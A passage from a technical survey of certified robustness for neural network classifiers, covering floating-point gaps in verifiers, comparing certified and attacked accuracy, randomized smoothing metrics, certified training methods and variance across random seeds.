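To show how serious the mismatch can be, they modified a digit classifier to behave differently depending on the arithmetic of the computer running it. Its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% in the targeted environments. They tried four types of attack on eight verifiers, some of them in several configurations. Every verifier detected the easiest attack, but none detected the two hardest. One of the two never took effect in any of the eight environments they tested, so it shows a gap in the verifiers rather than a failure in operation.

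Jia and Rinard had already attacked verification through floating-point errors in 2021, but according to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The newer attacks based on the order of addition can succeed even when the precision is the same.

### Accident or attack

Floating-point arithmetic can also break a mathematical property without any attacker. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a common replacement for sigmoid functions (smooth S-shaped curves), which take more computation:

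SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, the function always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A proof that the function never decreases would therefore hold in exact arithmetic but not for the program.

The decrease is only about 0.00000006. On its own, an error this small can change a verdict only where the worst-case margin is nearly zero. In a set of 10,000 test images, few certified images are likely to be that close, so ordinary 32-bit rounding should hardly change the certified accuracy. The problem is more likely with a number format that has fewer bits or with a very deep network.

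An attacker who controls the input can search for these borderline cases. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reordering the additions was enough to create adversarial inputs. But the attacker can exploit only differences that the network already has, so the certificate still holds for the deployed network if every point in the certified ball has a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

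Someone who controls the weights can do far more, because they can build a network that turns a tiny rounding difference into a completely different answer. This threat matters to a customer or regulator who receives a network and its certificate from a supplier they don't trust. It matters much less to a company that certifies a network it trained itself, unless someone could tamper with the weights before certification.

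Verifier bugs can arise without an adversary. The error in auto_LiRPA and Agate's invalid counterexamples both arose in normal development. Manino and colleagues also cite accidents in conventional software, where errors in converting between number types contributed to the loss of a $370 million rocket and to the deaths of soldiers when an air-defence missile failed. Neither accident involved a neural network, but programs that run neural networks have to make similar conversions.

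### Weighing the remedies

Directed rounding is the least disruptive remedy because it changes only the verifier. PyRAT's developers say it keeps their bounds valid in floating-point arithmetic, though their 2026 description, unlike the 2025 one, limits this claim to ordinary processors. Directed rounding does not detect bugs, and it ensures that the bounds hold for the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same order of operations and number format as that network.

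The operator can instead convert the deployed network to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Addition is then exact and gives the same total in any order, provided that no total exceeds the available range. Multiplication still rounds, but the maximum error is known. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification. The conversion may reduce the network's accuracy, and the operator then has to certify the converted version.

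Proof-producing verifiers address bugs most directly, because they output a proof that a separate program can check. For the toy network in the previous section that needed a split at x = 0, the proof would contain two cases and a lower bound for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole range and recompute the bounds with exact fractions. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for the proof. However, it also has to interpret the network's layers independently. If it took its description of an average-pooling layer from a faulty library, it would accept a proof that is valid only for a different network.

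Zhou and colleagues note that the existing approach works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proof records as a long-term goal for the competition. Such records would make the number of penalties much less important, because the organisers could check a proof without waiting for another entrant to refute it. The records would still not show whether the deployed program computes the same function as the verified model.

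The most direct way to close that gap is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested this with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 small C programs with known correct answers. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. About one in five of the verdicts they reached was therefore wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions helped little.

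Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools are not ready for neural networks, though an earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements between 2023 and 2024. Even a correct proof about C code relies on the compiler and the mathematical library to preserve the code's meaning, and the library can behave differently on different systems.

Until such tools improve, an operator can use an existing verifier to prove that the margin is above a limit t, rather than just above zero. If the deployed program's margin never differs from the exact one by more than t, the certificate also covers the program. For example, if each score may be wrong by up to 0.0005, t should be 0.001. Running test images on the actual hardware in batches of different sizes shows how large the differences typically are. These tests only estimate the maximum difference, and a network with malicious weights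 could pass every test and still fail in another environment.

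## Checking certified accuracy against attacks

An attack on the deployed network tests the theory, the verifier and the arithmetic together. If an altered input inside a certified region changes the network's answer, the certificate is false, whatever the cause. A failed attack does not prove that the certificate is true. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy is the share of images whose robustness remains unknown, provided both figures describe the same network, images and perturbation set. A wide gap can mean that the bound is loose, that the attack is weak, or both.

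### Matching the attack to the certificate

Small mismatches can invalidate the comparison. Many CIFAR-10 classifiers rescale the colour values before the first layer, usually by dividing them by about 0.25. If an attack program applies the limit of 2/255 after this step, the original image can change by only about 0.5/255, a quarter of the intended limit.

The choice of images also matters. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an attacked accuracy of 32.30% for one Tiny ImageNet network. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacked accuracy is an upper bound, so the first cannot exceed the second on the same images. Here the certified figure covers the first 500 images, while the attacked figure covers all 10,000, on which certified accuracy is 27.88%. For a network trained on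 a reduced-size version of ImageNet, the first 500 images instead understate certified accuracy, giving 5.6% compared with 13.96% on the full set. A random sample of 500 would rarely differ from the full set by more than about three points, so these 500 images are not representative.

Even when the certificates and attacks cover the same images, the operator should compare the results image by image, because totals can hide a successful attack on a certified image. If there is one, the next step is to confirm that the altered image lies exactly within the permitted set and that the deployed program gives the wrong answer again. If the certificate is deterministic, one confirmed case casts doubt on every other certificate from the same program.

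### What gradient attacks can miss

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point in the permitted ball. It computes how the network's loss changes with each colour value, then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the ball, the attack moves it back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point. De Palma trained networks with ten steps, each a quarter of the radius. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full radius from the original image.

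Both methods need a gradient to follow. Suppose a network has one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and its margin is

m(x) = 0.05 − ReLU(x − 0.9).

The network is vulnerable because the margin is negative when x is above 0.95. But the margin is constant below 0.9, so the gradient there is zero and PGD does not move. PGD succeeds only when it starts above 0.9, which happens in 5% of random starts. All of 50 random starts miss about 8% of the time. A network with ten inputs can keep its margin constant until all ten are above 0.9, and a random start then succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. A verifier that splits the one-input problem at the ReLU finds the counterexample immediately.

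The scale of a network's scores can also stop an attack. Multiplying them all by a large constant leaves the network's answers unchanged but can make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces these problems by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, which needs no gradients, alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoAttack as the standard way to measure resistance to attack.

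AutoAttack can still miss a vulnerability. In a flat region like the one in the toy network, random search finds no small improvements to build on. The attack also runs with fixed settings, so it does not adapt to an unusual defence. The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench show that even thousands of long searches can fail on a network known to be vulnerable.

Testing a network only with a weak attack can make it look highly robust when stronger attacks would fool it on nearly every image. De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using images altered by FGSM, a single-step attack. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy under multi-step attacks fell suddenly to almost zero about halfway through training, even though it still resisted FGSM. At 24/255, this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, had happened by the third of 30 passes through the data.

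### Attacking a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so the attack has to target that vote. A small change that fools the underlying network on the altered image itself does not contradict the certificate, because that answer is not part of the vote. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 28 from the image, while the certified radius may be 0.81, so such a change may not affect the vote either. Its failure to change the vote is poor evidence that the smoothed classifier is robust.

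Vote counts change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. An attacker can instead replace each vote with the probability that the network gives the correct class, average this over many noisy copies, and follow the gradient of the average. With 100 copies and 100 steps, one attack takes 10,000 gradient computations. Fewer copies make the gradient less reliable and the attack weaker. To test the deployed system, the attacker then submits the altered image to its prediction procedure, which draws fresh noise and uses its own number of copies and abstention rule.

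Abstentions should be counted separately, because an attacker may cause many of them without disproving any certificate. Suppose one class gets 95,000 of 100,000 votes for an image, and the certified radius is 0.81. After a change of length 0.75, that class's guaranteed vote share is only about 55%. If the service draws 100 copies, uses the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues with α = 0.001, and all votes go to two classes, it abstains unless one class gets at least 67 votes. In the worst case, where the vote share falls to the guaranteed 55%, the service would abstain about 99% of the time.

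A single wrong answer does not disprove the certificate either, because the random noise may have caused it. This is especially likely if the attacker tried thousands of altered images and kept the one that worked. A proper test draws a large new sample at the altered image. The certificate implies that the original class has more than half of the ideal vote there, so a confidence interval for that class's share entirely below one half is strong evidence that the certificate is false. Only a rate of false certificates well above α suggests a fault in the program.

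### One network at three radii

Lai and colleagues attacked one of their Lipschitz-bounded networks with AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 radii as its certificates. Many of its layers use a weight matrix of the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

known as a block reflector. Such a matrix reverses some directions and leaves the others unchanged. It preserves the length of every input, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The network, BRONet-M, classifies 81.1% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

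| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Undecided images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 620 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 1,440 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 2,220 |

The gap grows from 6.2 to 22.2 percentage points because certified accuracy falls much faster than accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy falls to about 70% at a radius of 36/255, while accuracy under AutoAttack reaches that level at 72/255. At 108/255, accuracy under AutoAttack is 62.6%, which matches the certified accuracy at roughly 54/255 if certified accuracy falls evenly between the measured radii. In both cases, the attack radius is about twice the certified radius. This could be because the margin typically shrinks at about half the maximum rate that the Lipschitz constant allows, which would make the bound loose by a factor of two, or because the attack often misses the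 nearest counterexample. The data in the table are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy at every radius, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that the certificates are correct. These totals are weak evidence. At 108/255, AutoAttack changed the answer on 1,850 correctly classified images, and the totals would be the same even if all 1,850 had certificates. Only an image-by-image comparison could rule that out.

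Lipschitz certificates also allow a more sensitive test than checking whether an attack changes the predicted class. If a network's Lipschitz constant is supposed to be 1, finding two inputs whose outputs are further apart than the inputs disproves the claim, even if the predicted class stays the same. Lai and colleagues made a related check on LOT, an earlier type of layer that approximates an orthogonal matrix iteratively. They measured the ratio of the layer's largest to smallest stretching factor, which should be 1. With randomly initialised weights, the ratio was still well above 1 after 50 iterations, five times the recommended number. Such a layer may increase the distance between some inputs, which would make the certified radii too large.

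Accuracy under attack is not directly comparable with certified accuracy when the two use different norms. BRONet-L, a larger version of the network, has an accuracy of 68.8% under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. For 42.5% of images, it has an ℓ2 certificate at 108/255, which covers changes of almost two brightness steps per colour value. At about two steps, its accuracy under attack is therefore around 26 points higher than its certified accuracy, partly because the certificates were designed for the ℓ2 norm.

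### Certified and adversarial training compared

The same comparison shows the downside of certified training. De Palma's CC-Dist and the AD-CERT method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both use an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to help train a second network of the same design, the student, for certification. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with attacked accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The teachers are De Palma's, and the CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

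| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Unperturbed images | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.23% | 1.2% (first 500 images) | 73.26% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 78.16% | 0.0% (first 500 images) | 41.62% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
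| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |

Other networks score higher in some columns. The standard network in the 2026 verification competition has a higher certified accuracy at 2/255, 66.04%, though the competition report gives no AutoAttack figure for it. The teachers are small, with seven layers. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported an attacked accuracy of over 70% at 8/255, using a much larger network and millions of generated training images. The gap between the best attacked accuracy and the best certified accuracy at this radius is therefore about 30 points, far larger than in the table.

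Most of the students' loss in certified accuracy comes from the networks themselves rather than the verifier. At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by only 0.85 points, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.69% of the images. The students also misclassify far more unperturbed images than the teachers do.

The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in either paper is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. This is higher than the attacked accuracy of both students, so SortNet is certainly more robust than they are on these test images. It is also only 1.2 points below the attacked accuracy of De Palma's teacher, so that teacher can be at most slightly more robust than SortNet, although its accuracy on unperturbed images is 23 points higher.

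Some adversarially trained networks have a certified accuracy well above zero. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for one teacher. Melis and colleagues tested other teachers and list approximately zero for all of them, but they too used only ten images per teacher. At a rate of 17.4%, all ten images would fail certification about 15% of the time.

### Combining the two kinds of training

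Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Training on interval bounds minimises an upper bound. Recent methods combine the two, for example with the weighted sum

(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_interval.

Here α is the weight on the interval bounds, between 0 and 1, not a failure probability. As Melis and colleagues reduced it on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose on both unperturbed and attacked images. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

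Training with a teacher model can improve this compromise. CC-Dist trains a student model to reproduce the teacher's features, the values just before the last layer, by penalising differences both at the attacked image and across the interval bounds. Compared with the same training without a teacher, CC-Dist at 2/255 raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 1.8 points, attacked accuracy by 1.6 and certified accuracy by 0.9. At 8/255, only accuracy on unperturbed images clearly improved.

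AD-CERT instead trains the student to give an attacked image the output probabilities that the teacher gives the original, while a separate term tightens the interval bounds. Matching the teacher's probabilities sets a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.05, the target is a score difference of ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training pushes this difference up without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, which is plausible, but their results do not isolate this effect.

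Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, which is 5.4 points below their AD-CERT result in the same comparison and 4.6 points below De Palma's average of 64.43% for CC-Dist. Its attacked accuracy was 69.97%, less than a point below De Palma's figure, so the retrained network resisted AutoAttack almost as well, but the verifier could prove robustness for fewer images. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might reduce the difference, so AD-CERT's 5.4-point advantage may reflect the set-up more than the methods. De Palma also notes that, as in earlier work, the tuning used the evaluation images. The proofs remain valid, but accuracy on new images may be slightly lower.

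### Certified training as a defence against attacks

De Palma and colleagues asked whether interval bounds can improve attacked accuracy when certification is not the goal. The weighted sum works poorly on deep networks, whose interval loss can be enormous at the start of training. They therefore also tested a product:

L_attack^(1−α) · L_interval^α.

If the attack loss is 2, the interval loss is a million and α is 0.1, the weighted sum is about 100,000, nearly all of it from the interval bounds, while the product is 7.4. With both losses tuned for certification on the 18-layer network at 8/255, the product reached a certified accuracy of almost 20% using intervals alone, while the sum certified almost nothing. Tuning the product this way greatly reduced its accuracy under attack.

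When tuned for attacked accuracy, however, both losses prevented catastrophic overfitting, even when training used FGSM at 24/255. With a noisier single-step attack at that radius, certified training methods took less computing time than five-step PGD training and produced networks that resisted AutoAttack better. On shallower networks with longer training, training with interval bounds alone outperformed ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty, which passes the radius through the network using the absolute values of the weights and ignoring the ReLUs. It needs only one extra pass and also prevented catastrophic overfitting.

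Certified training doesn't always reduce resistance to attack. De Palma and colleagues say it matched or beat multi-step training only in some settings, and the gains depend on the radius, network depth and training schedule. A change of 24/255 is almost a tenth of the full brightness range, much larger than the changes that most certified results cover.

### Narrowing the gap

Once the operator has both sets of results, only the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample need more work. For AD-CERT at 2/255, there are 331 of these, so attacking them instead of all 10,000 images allows 30 times as much computation per image for the same total. The attack can use the extra computation for more random starts or a separate search for each wrong class, or the operator can run a different type of attack.

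A longer time limit or a different sound verifier can raise the lower bound. With De Palma's limit of 600 seconds per image, verifying the 331 images would take at most 55 hours. For De Palma's teacher at the same radius, 7,326 images survived AutoAttack, and verifying them could take 51 days on one machine. Judging by the first 500 images, almost all of that time would produce no proof. De Palma found that, for adversarially trained networks on the larger datasets, starting branch and bound with looser but faster bounds made the verifier more effective.

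A complete verifier can help explain a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If it proves many images robust that a simpler method could not certify, the simpler method's bound is loose. If it finds counterexamples that the attack missed, the attack is weak. But a verifier usually settles the easier images first, so the rates of proofs and counterexamples among them may not apply to the images that remain.

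The benefit of extra computing time depends on the certificate. A complete verifier would eventually determine whether a ReLU network in exact arithmetic is robust on each image, though perhaps not within a practical time. More time does not improve a Lipschitz certificate with a fixed constant, so the operator needs a tighter constant or a different verifier. In randomized smoothing, more votes cannot raise the certified radius above the limit set by the true vote share. If attacks also fail on an image at a radius above that limit, more votes cannot show whether the smoothed classifier is robust there.

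## Ranking methods by certified scores

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and attacked accuracy is an upper bound. We can therefore be certain that one network is more robust than another on a given test set only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's attacked accuracy. SortNet's lead over CC-Dist and AD-CERT at 8/255 meets this condition, but few comparisons do. De Palma reports both scores for eight ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. The highest certified accuracy is 64.43% and the lowest attacked accuracy is 67.53%, so we can't be certain which network is more robust in any of the 28 pairs.

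Researchers rank methods by certified scores, and the ranking is often informative. But it can be wrong, depending on how the score averages over images, which bound the training used, which random seed the researchers drew, and whether the certificate covers the threat that matters.

### Average certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives every image its own radius, and many papers summarise these radii as the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a method can raise it by certifying more images or by certifying the same images at larger radii.

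Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the metric. They surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that introduced a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten relied on the average certified radius without having the highest certified accuracy at every radius.

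Their main example compares two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The constant classifier gives the same class for every image, so its vote is always unanimous and it is right on half the images. The 90% classifier gives the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its majority vote is always right. The table shows their average certified radius for three sampling budgets.

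| N | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of votes, N, increases. With 50 votes, the constant classifier scores higher despite being wrong on half the images, because the confidence interval lowers the second classifier's vote share from 90% to about 71%. With 100 votes, the share falls only to about 78%, and the second classifier moves ahead. But its radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius on the images it gets right keeps growing with N. Beyond N = 200, the constant classifier stays ahead. At N = 100,000, it scores about 1.91 and the second classifier about 1.26.

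These certificates are all valid, and the problem comes from averaging their radii. At N = 100,000, the 90% classifier certifies every image at a radius of 1.2, while the constant classifier certifies half of them. The constant classifier still has the higher average radius because it also certifies that half at a radius of 3.8, where the 90% classifier certifies nothing. With K classes, a constant classifier that always predicts the most common class averages at least 1/K of the largest radius that N samples can certify, so its average can exceed any given number if N is large enough.

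### The pull towards easy images

Even at a fixed budget, a method raises its average radius far more by improving on images that the network already classifies well. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising another image's share from 0% to 76%. Raising a share from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because the majority vote is still wrong.

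Sun and colleagues compared published training methods on CIFAR-10 with N = 100,000. The table gives some of their results for σ = 1.0. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images, MACER trains directly for larger certified radii, and CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently. The last row shows a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the weakness of the average.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
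|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Gaussian training has the lowest average, but its accuracy at radius 0 is the highest by more than eight points. It would be the best choice for an operator who expects only very small perturbations, but a poor one for an operator who needs a radius of 2.0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods are a real advance at large radii.

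To exploit the weakness, they started with Gaussian training and discarded every training image whose vote share was still low after 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data. They then trained more often on images with large radii and searched for noise that caused misclassification. At σ = 1.0 they had discarded 42% of the training images, yet their method had the highest average certified radius of the methods compared. Its lead over CAT-RS at that noise level far exceeds the variation across three training runs. At σ = 0.25 the reported average radius is 0.564, against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the mean over three runs is only 0.561, so the method at best equals CAT-RS.

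Their results are less clear about how much ignoring hard images reduces accuracy. With only the discarding step at σ = 0.25, accuracy at radius 0 fell only from 81.3% to 81.2%, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. Adding only the search for difficult noise lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. At this noise level, most of the loss on hard images therefore seems to come from training harder on easy images rather than from discarding hard ones.

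### Replacing the average

For a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius. If the budget may change, they recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares measured with a large N. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for a smaller budget without running the network again.

For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0, N = 100 and α = 0.01 requires 81 of the 100 votes. In the distribution for the method in the last row of the table, 31.6% of the images have a correct-class share of at least 81%, so certified accuracy would be about 31.6%. This is approximate because an image with a share of exactly 81% will sometimes get fewer than 81 votes.

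The same calculation shows that the sampling budget can also reverse the order of real methods. At a radius of 0.5 and N = 100,000, Gaussian training scores 36.5% and MACER 34.6%. An image needs about 70% of the votes to count at that budget, but at N = 100 and α = 0.001 it needs 84 votes out of 100. With that threshold, interpolating between the published radii gives about 24% for Gaussian training and 29% for MACER. At a fixed radius, a smaller budget favours methods whose votes are closer to unanimous.

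Comparing two models' distributions of vote shares does not always show which model is better. By the rule of Sun and colleagues, one model is better than another only if, at every vote share from 50% to 100%, more of its images reach that share. CAT-RS beats MACER in this sense at σ = 1.0, but neither CAT-RS nor Gaussian training beats the other. Someone choosing between those two has to decide which radius matters.

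### Why looser bounds can train better networks

For deterministic certificates, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether training with tighter bounds produces networks with higher certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, they trained the same convolutional architecture with each of five kinds of bound on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. To measure tightness separately, they applied all five kinds of bound to one ordinarily trained network and computed, for each, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

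| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The order almost completely reverses when the methods are used for training, which is known as the paradox of certified training. CROWN is the best of the five at certifying an existing network, but training with it gave a certified accuracy 16.6 points below that of interval training. Interval training also gave the best result in four of the other five combinations of dataset and network, and was less than a point behind in the fifth.

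Good networks exist for tighter bounds too. hBox bounds, for example, are always at least as tight as interval bounds, so on the best network that interval training could find, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good, and a perfect training procedure would find it. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the paradox arises because tighter bounds make good weights harder to find, and they identify two properties that could explain why.

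One is continuity, which CROWN's bounds can lack. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the only weight. The true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, CROWN uses zero as the ReLU's lower bound if the input's range extends at least as far below zero as above, and otherwise it uses the input itself. At w = 0 or just below, it uses zero and gives the exact minimum of 1. Just above w = 0, it uses x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, so the bound on the output drops from 1 to w, which is close to 0.

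The bound thus drops abruptly from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, although the network hardly changes. The gradient used in training does not reflect this drop. At w = 0.1, following the gradient increases w, which moves it further from the values just below zero where the bound is exact. A large network can have such a drop at every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training moves the first layer's weights along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, DeepZ and CROWN bound its output from above with a line of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the input's lower and upper limits. These limits depend on the weights, and later layers combine the resulting fractions into more complicated ones. With two hidden layers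 and 100 neurons in every layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

Interval bounds are continuous and have low sensitivity. hBox has low sensitivity but is discontinuous, DeepZ is continuous but highly sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are both discontinuous and highly sensitive. This fits the results, but five kinds of bound that differ in several ways at once are too few to isolate a cause.

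A more controlled experiment supports part of the explanation. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the intervals before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed. The jumping versions were tighter. At one setting, certified accuracy was 80.0% with the fixed amount, 81.8% with few jumps, and 57.0% with the most jumps. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but the harm from many jumps was much larger than the benefit. Attempts to repair the tighter bounds usually worsened another property, and none of the repaired versions outperformed intervals.

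Later methods avoid the conflict by using one bound for training and another for the proof. De Palma describes SABR, which computes intervals only over a small box around an attacked image, inside the full permitted ball. The training loss no longer bounds the worst case, so a branch-and-bound verifier is used for the proof after training. In De Palma's experiments, SABR reached a certified score of 35.16% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Jovanović and colleagues reported 29.0% for pure interval training at that radius, although with a smaller network. De Palma also cites 2025 work by Balauca and colleagues that smooths the training loss so that tight bounds become usable.

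For someone comparing methods, a bound's tightness is therefore a reason to verify with it, but not to train with it. A fair comparison of training methods should also use the same strong verifier for every network. Jovanović and colleagues used five different verifiers. They found that the one they used for each network usually gave it the best result among these bounds, but branch and bound might have narrowed the differences.

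### Differences between random seeds

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs of the same method give different networks. Certified accuracy varies more between runs when training works poorly. When Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals only slightly, its standard deviation over four seeds was 0.3 to 0.6 points, but it rose to as much as 22 points when they widened the intervals so much that training was close to failing.

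Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found an even larger spread. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the networks' certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with only 0.057 points for their ordinary accuracy.

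Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points. They conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, without attacks or bounds, whereas most of the eleven papers studied methods designed to produce certifiable networks. For networks from certified training, De Palma reports 95% confidence intervals over four to six runs, and those for certified accuracy are at most ±0.85 points. CC-Dist's 0.9-point lead at 2/255 over the same training without a teacher is larger than the uncertainty from random seeds. Sun and colleagues found standard deviations below half a point for their smoothing method, but over only three runs.

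The choice of radius also makes the networks look more different than they are. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified accuracy in the MNIST experiment fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the networks' typical certified radii, roughly a seventh of the radius tested. Le and Cao measured only certified accuracy, so some of the spread may come from how easy each network was to verify within five minutes.

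The small number of images cannot explain the spread on MNIST. Sampling 100 images gives a standard error of about five points, and all ten networks were tested on the same images. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 at every radius.

They repeated the experiment with images of the Martian surface, in which the network had to detect frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 at the sixth, and they used the 11.8 figure to claim that the spread exceeds nearly all published gains. The correlation between halves fell as low as 0.311, which they interpret as a sign that a lucky seed may not do as well on new images. With only 50 images in each half, sampling error alone could produce much of that drop.

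Le and Cao also object to training many networks and publishing the best one, since this tunes the seed on the test images. They are right when the goal is to compare methods, because the method gets credit for luck. But a certificate applies to a particular set of weights, so an operator who needs one network can legitimately choose the best of ten, as long as they then measure its certified accuracy on images not used to choose it.

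Changing the seed does not capture every source of variation. CC-Dist dropped 4.6 points when Melis and colleagues retrained it, while De Palma's confidence interval extends 0.24 points either way. A gain of two or three points between papers may therefore reflect differences in set-up, even if both papers used many seeds.

### A certificate for a different threat

A ranking by certified scores applies only to the threat covered by the certificate, and the order can differ for another threat. Graph neural networks are an early example of why rankings for different threats should be kept separate. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or remove connections between nodes. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues,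 2022) showed that processing a node's own features separately improves robustness, because changes to the connections leave those features intact.

Networks with this design were up to 11.1 times more certifiably robust than standard ones and performed up to 40% better under attack. Both results favour the design, but they are the largest gains on two different scales, so they do not show whether individual networks would rank in the same order by certificate as under attack. A certificate for a trained network also covers only changes made after training, because an attacker who alters the graph before training causes a different network to be produced.

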